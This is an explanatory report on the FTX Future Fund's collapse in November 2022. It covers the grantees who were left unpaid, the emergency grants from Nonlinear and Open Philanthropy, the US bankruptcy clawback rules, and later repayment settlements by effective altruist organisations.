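# Emergency support for FTX Future Fund grantees after the November 2022 collapse

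## What was the Future Fund, and what did its grantees lose?

The FTX Future Fund was a philanthropic fund that supported projects meant to improve humanity's long-term prospects, including artificial intelligence safety research, protection against pandemics and the growth of the effective altruism community. It opened in February 2022 and collapsed that November, when its source of money, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, went bankrupt. Some grantees never received the money the fund had promised them, and others feared they would have to return money they already had. Other funders in the same field then offered emergency grants.

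Effective altruism is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to find ways to help others as much as possible. They at first favoured cheap medical measures such as mosquito nets, and many later turned to threats to the whole of humanity. Sam Bankman-Fried became involved as an undergraduate. Over lunch, William MacAskill, a philosopher and one of the movement's founders, suggested to him that he could do more good by earning a fortune and giving it away than by working on animal welfare, according to a November 2022 New York Times article reprinted in the Khaleej Times. Bankman-Fried became a trader and in 2019 co-founded FTX, which was valued at $32 billion at its peak. He is now serving a 25-year prison sentence for fraud.

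At its launch, the FTX Future Fund (2022) planned to distribute at least $100 million that year and thought it could distribute as much as $1 billion. Bankman-Fried supplied most of the money, and three of his colleagues, Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh, made large contributions. All of it therefore came from people whose wealth was tied to FTX and its sister hedge fund, Alameda Research. The fund had no endowment. When the New York Times asked about one in October 2022, Bankman-Fried called his giving "more of a pay-as-we-go thing" and said he was not liquid enough to set money aside. The Future Fund's ability to keep its promises therefore depended on whether FTX could pay when the money fell due.

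### Three routes to a grant

The fund's staff treated 2022 as a year of experiments in how to give away very large sums quickly. The most unusual experiment was regranting, in which the fund authorised people called regrantors to recommend grants from individual budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars. The fund began with 20 regrantors in late February and had more than 100 by early April, along with over 60 "grant recommenders", who had no budget but could submit proposals on a short form. Staff screened each regrantor's proposal mainly for possible harms, conflicts of interest and effects on the community, and usually decided within 72 hours. The fund paid regrantors according to the volume and quality of their grants.

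Anyone could apply through the open call, which ran for three weeks from 28 February. It drew more than 1,700 applications, of which the fund accepted 69, or about 4%. Staff also made grants directly to projects that they had come across themselves and thought good. The fund published these figures in June 2022:

| Route | Grants and investments | Value | Of which under $50,000 | Of which on AI |
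|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regrantors | 168 | $31M | 110 | 60, worth $11M |
| Open call | 69 | $27M | 6 | 15, worth $5M |
| Staff-led | 25 | $73M | 3 | 1, worth $5M |
| All | 262 | $132M | 119 | 76, worth $20M |

(The values do not add up exactly because the fund rounded them.)

A small number of large grants made up most of the money, while many grantees received small ones. The 41 awards of $500,000 or more totaled $109 million, and the fund's staff awarded most of that money. The two largest grants on the fund's website were $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, which makes grants of its own, and $13.9 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism. The 119 awards under $50,000 totaled about $2 million, and nearly all of them came through regrantors.

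Work on AI received about 15% of the money, or about $20 million, and 29% of the awards. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* gives the same dollar figure for AI safety projects between February and June 2022. This probably slightly understates what the field received, because some grants that the fund filed under other areas also helped AI safety researchers. For instance, Inside Philanthropy's *The Philanthropic Fallout from the Collapse of FTX and Sam Bankman-Fried* (2022) lists Constellation, a shared office in Berkeley for AI safety work, under leadership development. Regrantors made four in five of the AI awards, which matters more for the events of November. AI safety had the most small, quick grants of any part of the portfolio.

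### The collapse

In early November 2022, reports that FTX's finances were shaky set off billions of dollars in withdrawals that the company could not meet. The Future Fund had stopped making payments by Wednesday 9 November, and its whole team resigned the next day. Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues (2022), in *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*, wrote that they could no longer process grants and had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the businesses that had funded them. They warned that there were probably "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor". FTX filed for bankruptcy on Friday 11 November.

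(Some later accounts put the resignation on the 11th as well. The post itself carries the date of the 10th, and Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022) also has the team resigning on the Thursday.)

The letter did not list the grants at risk or give a total. Beckstead and colleagues gave grantees an email address and said they would answer questions as best they could in their personal capacities, since they no longer worked for the fund. Grantees therefore had no serving staff to ask on 11 November whether a payment would arrive.

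### What position a grantee could be in

A grantee's problems depended on how far payment had progressed. In the simplest case, the grantee had been promised money but not yet paid. That person lost the whole grant but owed nothing.

The fund paid some grants in instalments, especially those covering several years, so a grantee with a larger award might have received part of it. A different Bankman-Fried foundation, Building a Stronger Future, also paid in instalments and had promised $5 million to the news organisation ProPublica. Kahn (2022) reported in *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity* that ProPublica had received the first instalment in February 2022 and that those due in April 2023 and April 2024 were on hold. ProPublica said it would carry on with other resources, which would have been much harder for a small group that had already hired staff for a three-year project.

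Some grantees had received their full grants but did not know whether to spend them. 1Day Sooner, a nonprofit that works on pandemic preparedness and vaccines, had received $350,000 in August. A spokesperson told Bloomberg News that it had not spent the money and had no immediate plans to (*Sam Bankman-Fried's Red Flags Were Seen In All Corners Of His Empire*, 30 November 2022). An earlier grant of $25,000 had come from North Dimension Inc., one of the companies in the bankruptcy, and that money was gone. Grantees had a legal worry, since a bankrupt company can sometimes recover payments it made before it failed, and a moral one, since the money might have belonged to FTX's customers. A grantee who froze the money for either reason could plan little better than one who had never received it.

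The last group had no agreement with the Future Fund and expected money from an organisation that the fund was supposed to pay first. Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), the main adviser to the donors Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, noted in a footnote to its call for emergency applications that anyone awaiting a regrant from an affected grantee could also be in difficulty. Nobody seems to have counted these people, but the fund had encouraged grantees to regrant its money. For example, its $15 million to Longview was for Longview's own grantmaking in areas such as nuclear weapons policy.

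A few organisations avoided losses because they had turned down the Future Fund's money. Our World in Data, which publishes statistics on global problems, rejected an offer of $7.5 million after its own checks, and the research organisation MITRE rejected $485,000. Neither told Bloomberg News why it had declined.

### Why so many had nothing to fall back on

An established charity usually has several donors and enough savings to cover some months of costs, but a person with a $30,000 regrant usually has neither, because the grant is their salary or tuition. The Future Fund sought out such people. It wanted to help professionals, academics and students leave their current work for something more relevant to the long-term future, and it was willing to fund individuals who applied directly. Those who accepted had often given up another income to do so.

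The fund's fast decisions made this worse. Payment still had to wait for due diligence, university paperwork and bank accounts, and in the meantime people enrolled, moved and made plans because their grants had been approved. The regranting trial ran until the end of September. More than $100 million had been set aside for it and only $31 million awarded by mid-June, so much more could still have been awarded over the summer. Awards from those last months were the most likely to still be unpaid in November.

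It is unclear how many individuals were affected. One grantee told Reuters reporter Elizabeth Howcroft that hundreds of university students had received between $10,000 and $50,000, a guess based on the numbers in online groups. Howcroft (2023), in *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment*, could confirm from the fund's website only that at least 20 researchers at leading universities had grants of more than $100,000 each, and that university-linked projects had received over $13 million in all. The guess looks high because in June the fund counted only 119 awards under $50,000 to recipients of all kinds. It could still be right if regranting sped up over the summer or if other grantees passed money on to students.

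Korbinian Kettnaker, a Future Fund grantee, had to interrupt his doctorate less than twelve weeks after the collapse. He had begun it in October 2022, in the philosophy of computer science at the University of Cambridge, and expected it to take four years. The Future Fund had awarded him $158,000. His fees were about £27,000 a year and his stipend was to be £18,000, so the grant would have covered nearly three years. The money had not arrived by November, but he expected it in time for his first end-of-term bill, and he did not at first realise that the news about FTX affected him. His college gave him until 31 January to find another source of funding. He found none, asked the university to hold his place for the rest of the academic year, and left on 1 February.

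The Altruistic Agency depended on its founder, a software developer with more than 15 years' experience, who set it up in January 2022 to give free technical help to effective altruist groups. With a grant from another funder, the EA Infrastructure Fund, he worked with around 45 organisations and individuals in the first half of the year and estimated that he had saved them at least 900 hours. One of the people he helped was a Future Fund regrantor, who suggested that he apply for money to hire staff. He then planned to employ a developer and a director of operations in 2023 and to pay himself a salary. He had chosen to move to Brussels and set up a Belgian foundation there, and his employment contract would also have met the conditions for his residency.

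The agency had chosen to become a Belgian public interest foundation, which needs approval by royal decree. Until that came through, it could not open a bank account, complete the Future Fund's checks or receive the grant. On 9 November the founder learned that payments had stopped. He had lost his whole budget for the following year and went back to looking for an income. Yet he thought he had "dodged a bullet", since he had signed nothing and held no money from FTX. He also remarked that the funds had turned out not to be really "committed". Like Kettnaker, the agency had treated an approved grant as settled before it was paid.

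### How much went unpaid

The Future Fund's website said that the fund had awarded about $160 million in grants by 1 September 2022, according to Kahn. That total includes both paid and unpaid grants, but it is often cited as the amount left unpaid. Two days after Kahn's article, Inside Philanthropy gave the same number as "grantee commitments", while adding that it was unclear how much the fund had promised before the collapse. "Commitments" is a reasonable word for a total of awards, but readers can easily take it to mean money still owed. The website could also include money that nobody would ever collect. MITRE had declined a grant and had to ask the fund to remove it from the site.

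The September total may not include regrants, which the website listed on a separate page and which came to a little over $30 million. If it leaves them out, the fund had awarded around $190 million. The June figures make this less likely. By then the fund had awarded $132 million, including regrants, and expected to make about $25 million of further grants soon. Together these come to $157 million, very close to the September total.

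The best estimate of the unpaid grants is about $90 million, a figure Bloomberg News attributed to an unnamed person familiar with the matter. No public list of grants supports it. It is easily confused with the $90 million that the FTX Foundation said in October 2022 it had given away through the Future Fund. The New York Times could not establish how much of that money had reached recipients and how much was for later instalments. Both figures could be right. Bloomberg's source said the website was out of date by November, and total awards of around $180 million would allow for $90 million paid and $90 million unpaid. On any of these totals, the fund failed to pay roughly half of what it had awarded.

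A few dozen large grants probably accounted for most of that money, given how the June portfolio was divided. The small grants added little to the total, though some were a person's entire income, as for a student with a college bill to pay.

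## Who offered emergency money, and on what terms?

Nonlinear, a small nonprofit that supports AI safety projects, offered money to Future Fund grantees on 13 November 2022, two days after FTX filed for bankruptcy. *Announcing Nonlinear Emergency Funding* (Woods, Spartz and Spartz, 2022) invited any grantee who would benefit substantially from less than $10,000 to fill in a form, which it said would take under ten minutes. Nonlinear called this bridge funding, a small, fast grant that covers costs until the recipient finds longer-term money. It modelled the offer on Covid Fast Grants, a 2020 programme that aimed to give scientists a decision on coronavirus research within 48 hours, but promised only to reply as soon as possible. It did not restrict the offer to particular fields.

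The grants came out of Nonlinear's small operating budget, so the announcement also asked other funders to help. Readers asked whether any of the money had come from FTX, because Nonlinear had been awarded a $250,000 Future Fund grant. Drew Spartz replied that the emergency fund was outside the scope of that grant and would not draw on it. The money would come from Nonlinear's other funds, the team's own pockets and people who had taken well-paid jobs in order to donate. Emerson Spartz was donating a six-figure sum to Nonlinear each year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which makes grants for work on existential risk and is largely funded by Jaan Tallinn, had given Nonlinear $600,000.

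Minh Nguyen, an intern who worked on the fund, commented under Woods and colleagues' post that the fund had received about 40 applications by 4 December and approved about ten of the most urgent. Around eight applicants had asked for an answer within a week, and one needed it in under three days. Staff prioritized personal financial emergencies and projects that would otherwise have to stop. If all ten grants were under the $10,000 limit, Nonlinear had approved less than $100,000 by that date. Nguyen recalled Woods planning to give out a six-figure sum, so the fund may have given more later, but neither the announcement nor the comments under it include a final number of grants or a total paid. The fund has since closed and directs applicants to Open Philanthropy, SFF and other funders.

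### Whether to trust Nonlinear

Four hours after the announcement, an anonymous commenter posted second-hand allegations that Nonlinear's leaders had mistreated employees and interns and had failed to meet financial and other obligations to them. The commenter later called this gossip "without hard substantiating evidence" but still thought it basically accurate. Kat Woods denied the allegations, said that one unhappy former employee had been spreading them widely, and offered to show bank records and recorded interviews to the Centre for Effective Altruism. An intern and a former colleague vouched for the team. Another commenter quoted harsh employee reviews of a company Emerson Spartz had previously run. Woods later marked her denial under Nonlinear's announcement as no longer endorsed.

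Nobody in the discussion accused Nonlinear of failing to pay a grant, but the claim about money owed to staff still mattered because these applicants had just lost one promised payment and could not easily absorb losing another. However, Nguyen described the emergency grants as unconditional, so a recipient would not be working for Nonlinear. The anonymous commenter would not have applied but thought that others could reasonably consider it. This was sensible advice for someone with rent due, since the application took ten minutes and the main risk was making plans before the money arrived.

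### Two smaller proposals

*FTX-collapse-related resources*, an Effective Altruism Forum page that collects offers of help, lists an AI Safety Microgrant Round that Chris Leong announced on 14 November. It offered up to $2,000 per grant from a total of $6,000 and was open to people in AI safety generally. On 15 November, another forum user proposed crowdfunding to replace the lost grants. Readers gave that post a final score of 5 points, compared with 415 for Open Philanthropy's call, published the next day.

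### Open Philanthropy's call

Open Philanthropy was the largest remaining funder in the field, and its call of 16 November covered biosecurity, AI risk, and building the part of the effective altruism community concerned with the long-term future. Its staff thought few Future Fund grantees worked on global health or animal welfare. They contacted the promising ones in those areas individually and let anyone they had missed use the same form.

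Grantees could apply if the Future Fund had not paid some or all of what it had promised, or if they had received their money but wanted to set it aside for FTX's creditors or depositors. Open Philanthropy had not decided how to treat the second kind of request and did not know whether the law would let grantees return the money. It told them to apply if in doubt, but not to assume they would get a grant. The call was also open to anyone whose funding the collapse had disrupted in some other way. In answer to questions, staff confirmed that organisations reluctant to pay salaries out of FTX money could apply, as could grantees with enough savings to last for months.

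The form required very little information. One applicant reported that it told people to attach their Future Fund proposal and not to write anything new, and that it asked how much the fund had promised and how much was still unpaid. An early version also had boxes for descriptions of under 20 and under 150 words, but these were later removed. The applicant thought staff planned to ask for details afterwards if they needed them.

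Applicants could give a deadline. Staff gave priority to people who needed a quick answer and whose work seemed highly likely to clear the funding bar (the lowest expected value for money at which a funder will make a grant). They aimed to decide less certain cases by the applicant's deadline, or within six weeks if the application was not urgent, but warned that they might take longer. An answer six weeks after the call opened would have come on 28 December, in time for Kettnaker to meet his college's deadline but too late for someone relying on a November payment.

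Open Philanthropy judged applications from affected Future Fund grantees by the same test it used in its other longtermist programmes, which was whether the work was a cost-effective way to improve the long-term future. It expected to reject "possibly a sizeable fraction" of them because its bar was rising. Holden Karnofsky (2023), in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*, later estimated that about 55% of Open Philanthropy's own recent longtermist funding would have met the new bar. Its one concession to applicants was to consider the benefits of stability and continuity. The call for applications did not specify how much these would count, so applicants could not tell whether they might be enough to get a project just below the bar funded.

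Other donors could also help if there was a serious chance that they would give more than $250,000. Staff said they could not answer emails from anyone else. Bastian Stern, who posted the call, said these donors could pay into Open Philanthropy's effort or ask it to forward particular kinds of applications, with the applicants' permission. He acknowledged that a donor who paid in was "effectively funging" Open Philanthropy, meaning that the gift would largely replace money Open Philanthropy would have spent anyway. Donors who wanted to help additional grantees therefore had good reason to ask for applications instead. Forwarding also gave applicants a second chance with someone who might judge their work differently. Stern did not say how many donors took up either option or how much they gave.

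### The proposal to insure grantees against clawbacks

Some grantees had received their money but were afraid to spend it, because the FTX estate (the bankrupt companies under court supervision) might demand it back, which is known as a clawback. A commenter asked whether Open Philanthropy had considered guaranteeing to cover any such demand. Grantees could then spend the money they had, and Open Philanthropy would pay only if the estate succeeded. If the estate had a one-in-ten chance of recovering a $50,000 grant, the guarantee would cost $5,000 on average, compared with $50,000 to replace the grant.

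Another commenter objected that insurance would change those odds, because people are more likely to sue someone who can pay. An uninsured philosophy student is hardly worth suing, since the student has little money and could file for bankruptcy. If a wealthy foundation guaranteed the same student's grant, the estate would have much more reason to sue and less reason to settle for a reduced sum. This weakens the case for a guarantee, but legal costs aside, a guarantee would be as expensive as replacing the grant only if the estate were certain to recover it. The commenter also thought insurance looked cheaper than replacing the money unconditionally.

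The same commenter considered grantees who felt morally bound to return money that no court had ordered them to repay. Insuring them fully could be expensive, since they would decide how much to return and the insurer would pay for it. The commenter proposed that the insurer cover legal claims in full but only match voluntary repayments that grantees made with their own money.

Open Philanthropy staff said that "for various reasons" they did not expect to offer a guarantee. They later added that they were still working out the details and that worried grantees should apply for replacement money anyway.

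One reader of Woods and colleagues asked whether the estate could take all $60 from an organisation that had received $100 from the Future Fund, spent $50 of it and then received $10 from Nonlinear. Another reader answered that the organisation's bank balance should not change the size of the claim, but might affect whether the estate pursued the claim and how much it could collect. Drew Spartz, who had spoken to lawyers and to investors in distressed debt, was less concerned than some people in the community, especially about very small grants.

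### What Open Philanthropy is known to have funded

Open Philanthropy's public grant pages cover only part of the programme. The largest amount on any page that mentions the programme is $753,162, which Open Philanthropy recommended for career-transition support for an unstated number of individuals. That figure was last updated in March 2024. According to the page, many other recipients, such as organisations, are listed elsewhere. One was the University of Maryland, for which Open Philanthropy recommended $350,000 over three years to support Tom Goldstein's research on how neural networks generalise to data they have not seen in training.

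Together these grants come to about $1.1 million. The real total is at least that and could be many times higher, because organisations had held the Future Fund's largest grants. The figures are for grants that Open Philanthropy recommended, and the pages do not give payment dates. Alexander Berger (2023), in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*, listed the programme among the year's highlights without giving an amount. Five months after the call, a commenter asked how many grants, if any, it had led to, and got no reply.

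Ajeya Cotra (2023) wrote in *New roles on my team* that she had started making grants for Open Philanthropy in October 2022 and was soon working full time on what she called "FTXFF bailout grants". She returned to more normal work in about late January 2023. Until October 2023 she was also the only person there who focused mainly on technical AI safety. The two months she spent on these grants suggest that there were many applications, but don't show how many succeeded. They also suggest that some applicants waited longer than six weeks, unless the later work was all on late applications. The form had no announced closing date and was still open when Open Philanthropy published the Maryland grant.

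### SFF, the LTFF and other help

Neither SFF nor the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) appears to have set up a special programme for these grantees. *FTX-collapse-related resources* lists no dedicated offer from either funder, and grantees seem to have had to apply in the ordinary way. The LTFF, a donor-supported fund that made many small grants to AI safety researchers, was an obvious place to apply for someone who had lost a $30,000 regrant. SFF helped indirectly, since its earlier grant had gone into Nonlinear's budget.

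The LTFF could at least answer fairly quickly, with a median response time of 29 days according to the grant report *April 2023* (Asya Bergal, 2023). Applications rose from an average of 35 a month in late 2021 to 69 a month in 2022. At the end of 2022 the LTFF raised its bar to a level at which it would have turned down 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year. The EA Infrastructure Fund, another possible source of small grants, may have been inactive. On 6 December a forum user asked why it seemed to have stopped both making grants and paying those it had approved, in a post that links to Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events*.

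Some people offered help other than money. Volunteers ran a peer support network, and on 21 November the organisation High Impact Professionals announced a service to match affected grantees with jobs.

The main options for a grantee who needed money were as follows:

| Funder | Speed | Size of grant | Who could apply | Test | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear | As soon as possible, most urgent first | Under $10,000 | Any Future Fund grantee | Urgent need, or work that would otherwise stop | About 10 approvals from 40 applications by 4 December 2022 |
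| Open Philanthropy | Urgent, strong cases first; six-week target for non-urgent ones | No stated limit | Affected grantees, mainly in three fields | Cost-effectiveness, with some weight for continuity | At least $1.1M recommended |
| LTFF (ordinary grants) | Median of 29 days | Mostly small | Anyone working in its field | Its own bar, raised at the end of 2022 | No separate figure |

Nonlinear mainly considered how badly a person needed the money, while Open Philanthropy mainly considered how good the project was. Someone with a strong project could live on Nonlinear's money while waiting for Open Philanthropy's decision. The two offers did not fully cover people who needed more than $10,000 and whose projects fell below Open Philanthropy's bar. For Kettnaker, $10,000 would have covered about two months of fees and living costs.

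### Rescue or three months' notice

Readers argued about those people under a post in which Karnofsky explained what FTX's troubles meant for Open Philanthropy. One wanted it to increase its longtermist spending considerably over the next year or so. Another replied that FTX's support did not prove that a project deserved Open Philanthropy's. This commenter expected one or two years of recession or slow growth, when a project below the bar might never find another funder, so keeping it alive could waste several years of funding. The commenter argued that if the weakest fifth of the Future Fund's projects were not worth funding, they should close, and their staff could receive exit grants of about three months while they found something else to do. The commenter accepted that this might discourage people from starting new projects, but worried that knowingly funding weak ones would harm the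 community's judgement.

A third reader thought Open Philanthropy should give some weight to the Future Fund's choices. The Future Fund's staff had already assessed these projects, so Open Philanthropy could ask them which share of their grants they were most enthusiastic about and plan to fund those. The reader expected each additional dollar to do an unusual amount of good, because the people and ideas were as good as before and only the money was missing. But the reader agreed that the bar for funding had to rise somewhat after such a large and unexpected loss.

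Success in the Future Fund's highly selective open call was some evidence of a project's quality. But most of the AI grants were regrants, and approval of a regrant reflected one regrantor's opinion more than a thorough assessment by staff. Open Philanthropy revisited some of these decisions when it set its new funding bar, ranking a number of grants from FTX-associated funders alongside its own, according to Karnofsky.

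A funder can make an exit grant without deciding whether the project was any good, because someone who left a job after a grant was approved needs time to find new work even if the project was weak. Exit grants also cost little, since three months of support costs a twelfth as much as a three-year project. But three months of support is of little use to a doctoral student who needs three more years to finish, and money spent winding down weak projects can't go to strong ones.

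Open Philanthropy did not announce any "exit grants", but its $753,162 in career-transition support may have served a similar purpose for some individuals. It may also simply have replaced Future Fund grants that were already for career changes, as many of the fund's grants to individuals were.

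## Could grantees be made to return money already paid?

Under US bankruptcy law, the FTX estate could demand money back from grantees who had done nothing wrong, including those who had already spent it. The U.S. Code's *Title 11—Bankruptcy* gives an estate two main kinds of clawback claim. A preference claim covers certain payments from the 90 days before the filing, and a fraudulent transfer claim covers certain transfers from the two years before it. Both are meant to protect creditors if a failing company pays its favourites first or gives its assets away, since recovering that money leaves more to share among everyone else it owes.

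### Preference claims

A preference claim undoes a payment that put one creditor ahead of the others. The U.S. Supreme Court has listed five conditions. The payment must benefit a creditor, settle a debt that already existed, come while the company was insolvent, fall within 90 days before the bankruptcy (one year for company insiders), and leave that creditor with a larger share than it would otherwise have received. FTX filed on 11 November 2022, so the 90-day period began on 13 August.

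Preference rules are hard to apply to grants because they require an existing debt. According to the law firm Cooley's *Bankruptcy Preferences FAQ*, a payment on an old debt counts as a preference, but cash in advance does not. If the Future Fund signed a binding agreement in June and paid in September, it was probably paying a debt. If it simply sent someone a gift, there was no debt.

Very small grants had more protection because, in a business bankruptcy filed in late 2022, the estate could not bring a preference claim over a transfer worth less than $7,575. The current U.S. Code also requires an estate to make reasonable checks and consider any defences it could reasonably know about before bringing a preference claim.

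### Fraudulent transfer claims

A payment can be a fraudulent transfer even if the recipient did nothing wrong. One type of claim applies when the company made the payment with actual intent to hinder, delay or defraud its creditors. The other type doesn't require fraud by anyone. It applies when the company received less than "reasonably equivalent value" in return and was in serious financial trouble, for example because it was insolvent or had too little capital left to run its business.

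The second version fits a grant well, since a donor usually gets nothing back that it could pass on to creditors. The estate would still have to show that FTX was in financial trouble when it made the grant. *Not just one bad apple*, by the writer Molly White, reports that the estate later sued the rival exchange Binance and argued in that suit that FTX was certainly insolvent by early 2021. If so, FTX was insolvent throughout the Future Fund's existence.

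A recipient who acted in good faith can keep the money to the extent that they gave the company value for it. The U.S. Code defines value as property or the settling of a debt, so research that might benefit humanity would probably not count. One forum commenter suggested that a grant had given FTX value by improving its reputation, but FTX could not use that reputation to pay its creditors.

A binding grant agreement gave the grantee a better defense against a fraudulent transfer claim, because settling a debt counts as value, but it also made a preference claim easier. That defense might not help much, because the estate can also cancel obligations that an insolvent company took on for too little in return.

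In 1998, Congress created a protection for charitable gifts, but it was little help to Future Fund grantees. It covers donations to qualified charities of up to 15% of the donor's gross annual income, and larger donations if they match the donor's usual practice. However, it applies only if the donor is a natural person and did not actually intend to defraud creditors.

### Following the money to later recipients

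Section 550 of the US Bankruptcy Code lets an estate pursue people who received the money from the first recipient. They have a defence if they gave something of value in exchange, acted in good faith and did not know that the original payment could be undone. The value can go to whoever paid them, so a grantee's employees and suppliers are fairly safe. Someone who received a regrant is more exposed because they may have given nothing in exchange.

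The Future Fund paid grants from several sources. Alameda Research and North Dimension were part of the bankruptcy, but the FTX Foundation, a nonprofit corporation, was not. Grants from the foundation were therefore harder for the estate to recover, though it could still try if the money had originally come from a bankrupt company.

Some grants may have come from donor-advised funds, accounts used for charitable giving. If an FTX employee had put their salary into one, the grantee would have had a strong defence, because the employee had worked for the money.

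### A worked example

Suppose that Alameda paid a researcher $50,000 on 1 July 2022 and another $50,000 on 1 September:

| Payment | Days before the filing | Preference claim | Fraudulent transfer claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 July | 133 | No, too early | Possible |
| 1 September | 71 | Possible if it settled an existing debt | Possible |

If the September payment was an instalment due under a signed agreement, the estate could try to recover it as a preference without proving that anyone meant to cheat creditors. If it was a new gift, the estate would need a fraudulent transfer claim, as it would for the July payment.

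Spending the money would not protect the researcher. If the researcher had spent $20,000 of the July payment on an assistant's wages, the assistant could keep the wages, but the estate could still claim the full $50,000 from the researcher.

Suppose Alameda gave the money to the FTX Foundation on 1 July and the foundation paid the researcher on 1 September. The relevant date would probably be 1 July, when the money left the bankrupt company. That would be too early for a preference claim unless a court treated the foundation as an insider.

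### What lawyers told grantees

Molly Kovite, a lawyer at Open Philanthropy whose team followed the bankruptcy, published general guidance within days of the filing. She could not advise grantees individually because Open Philanthropy was her client. She expected the process to take years, and told grantees they would receive formal notice of any claim against them and have a chance to defend themselves or negotiate. Her husband had a Future Fund grant that was more than 90 days old, and the couple had decided not to commit any more of it for the time being.

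Kovite also wrote that the estate would "probably" ask for money back from anyone whom a bankrupt FTX company had paid since about 11 August. This alarmed some readers, including one who had spoken to lawyers who apparently thought these preference claims very unlikely to apply to Future Fund grantees. Kovite then clarified that she meant grantees would probably get a demand letter, which costs almost nothing to send. She advised them to check which entity had paid them. People with a binding agreement for money they had not yet received might be able to file a claim, though she warned that there might be nothing left to pay it.

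Open Philanthropy's outside lawyers warned in an explainer that the estate could sue without first sending a letter, and that a grantee who did not answer a lawsuit would probably lose by default, even with a good defence. Grantees outside the United States could argue that an American court had no power over them. The estate might then have to enforce its judgment in a foreign court, which the lawyers thought worthwhile only for larger sums.

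Legal costs also protected people with small grants in the United States. One commenter guessed that the estate's junior lawyers billed $750 to $1,000 an hour. At the higher rate, 50 hours of work would cost as much as the estate could recover from a $50,000 grant.

The estate seems to have made a similar calculation. A court-appointed examiner reported in May 2024 that the estate's lawyers had a list of over 1,200 charitable donations, had pursued the largest first, and had concluded that the smallest were not worth the cost of further action. The examiner did not give the cutoff, and Kovite knew of many people with grants under $50,000 who had received letters.

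### Was it right to keep the money?

Even grantees who wanted to give the money back had a reason to wait, because they might have to pay a second time if they returned it outside the proper legal process. Early advice on the Effective Altruism Forum was therefore to neither return nor spend the money, at least for a few days. Open Philanthropy's call for applications was partly for people who wanted to set their grants aside.

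Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, argued on 12 November that people had no duty to return money they had received for work already done. He compared a grantee who had done the work to an electricity company, which would not refund FTX for power it had already supplied. This is a good argument for someone who turned down other paid work to take a grant, but a much weaker one for someone who still has half the grant in the bank.

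Another forum user, a self-described outsider to effective altruism, thought readers were applying Yudkowsky's argument too broadly. The user believed that unspent money belonged to FTX's customers and that grantees should actively help the estate recover it. They argued that the movement's leaders had repeatedly denied that good ends justify any means, so its members could hardly defend keeping stolen money by citing the good it would do. They also thought voluntary repayment would help the movement distance itself from Bankman-Fried. The post suggested writing to FTX's new chief executive, which one reader warned was probably very bad legal advice. The user agreed that people should take advice first.

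A commenter was less sure that repayment through the estate would be fair, because lawyers or institutional investors might end up with much of the money, and perhaps only part of what the Future Fund gave away was stolen. If so, a fair repayment might be about 20% of each grant. The outsider replied that nobody had authorised grantees to make such decisions on behalf of the money's owners. That seems right for unspent money, and the commenter's doubts were a better reason to hold it than to spend it.

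The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on AI safety, announced in *Funding from FTX* (2022) that its $1.25 million grant "morally (if not legally)" belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. It set the full amount aside and returned it in 2024, less legal and administrative costs. ARC had spent little of the grant and had other supporters willing to replace it. It thought the question was harder for organisations that had already spent their money, especially on projects they would not otherwise have started. Some university researchers also tried to repay their grants before anyone could order them to, according to a Reuters report summarised by the American Bankruptcy Institute (ABI, 2023).

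Whether a charity should repay money it has already spent is a harder question. One commenter thought charities had a weaker excuse for not repaying than individuals did. A researcher who spends a year on a project has given up other earnings, while a charity that spends $500,000 on cancer research has done what it exists to do. But to repay the grant, the charity would have to take $500,000 from later work or raise it from other donors.

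### Effective Ventures repays everything from 2022

Effective Ventures was the legal home of several effective altruist organisations, including the Centre for Effective Altruism and the careers service 80,000 Hours. Its US and UK charities settled separately with the estate and together paid $26,786,503, equal to everything they had received from FTX and the FTX Foundation in 2022, according to its *EV updates* of December 2023. The US charity paid about $22.5 million and the UK charity $4,246,503.

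The US charity had also received about $2.7 million from FTX sources in 2018 and 2019, which the estate let it keep. In a discussion started by Oliver Habryka, who runs the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, a commenter suggested that Effective Ventures had no workable defence for the 2022 money and had agreed to repay all of it in return for keeping the older money. The estate's claims to the older money were weaker because some of the payments were more than four years old and it was less clear that Alameda had been insolvent in 2018.

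Habryka guessed that Open Philanthropy was covering the cost, but Effective Ventures did not name a donor. Effective Ventures said all the money had either come from FTX originally or gone towards the settlement with the original donor's knowledge and support. It also promised not to use new donations for the settlement.

The US settlement was good news for grantees of Effective Ventures' projects. The estate told the court that suing many of the smaller grantees would have cost too much, and that they might have had additional defences.

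GiveWell, which recommends charities, received $1.5 million of FTX money through another charity, the New Venture Fund, and passed it on to other organisations in May 2022. The estate proposed that the two charities each repay half, less costs. GiveWell paid $625,000 from its unrestricted funds, and the estate explicitly agreed not to pursue the organisations that GiveWell had funded.

### Lightcone fights and settles

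Lightcone runs LessWrong, a discussion site where many AI safety researchers publish. It received about $4 million in FTX grants in 2022 and had spent nearly all of the money on LessWrong, the AI Alignment Forum and shared offices by the time of the collapse. Lightcone offered the estate a settlement of about $700,000. According to Habryka, this was most of the roughly $900,000 Lightcone held in assets and cash, and more than it had left unspent and uncommitted when FTX failed. The estate rejected the offer without making a counteroffer, and sued for about $5 million in 2024.

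The extra $1 million was a deposit that FTX had paid for Lightcone during a property purchase. A title company was holding it in escrow, keeping it for both sides until the sale was complete. The sale closed on 4 November 2022, a week before FTX filed for bankruptcy, and the title company then could not reach anyone at North Dimension to return the deposit. Habryka said that Lightcone had never owned the money and that it had tried to put the estate in touch with the title company.

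The complaint listed six transfers between 3 March and 3 October 2022. Three fell within the 90-day preference window, and all six were recent enough for a fraudulent transfer claim.

Forum users asked why Lightcone had not returned the money. Habryka answered that Lightcone had run out of money by early 2023 and was in debt until around the third quarter of that year. He had asked his two largest funders for money to repay FTX's creditors. Open Philanthropy declined, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave barely enough to cover existing debts. He admitted that Lightcone had not answered some of the estate's messages, on the advice of several lawyers, and said he later considered this a mistake.

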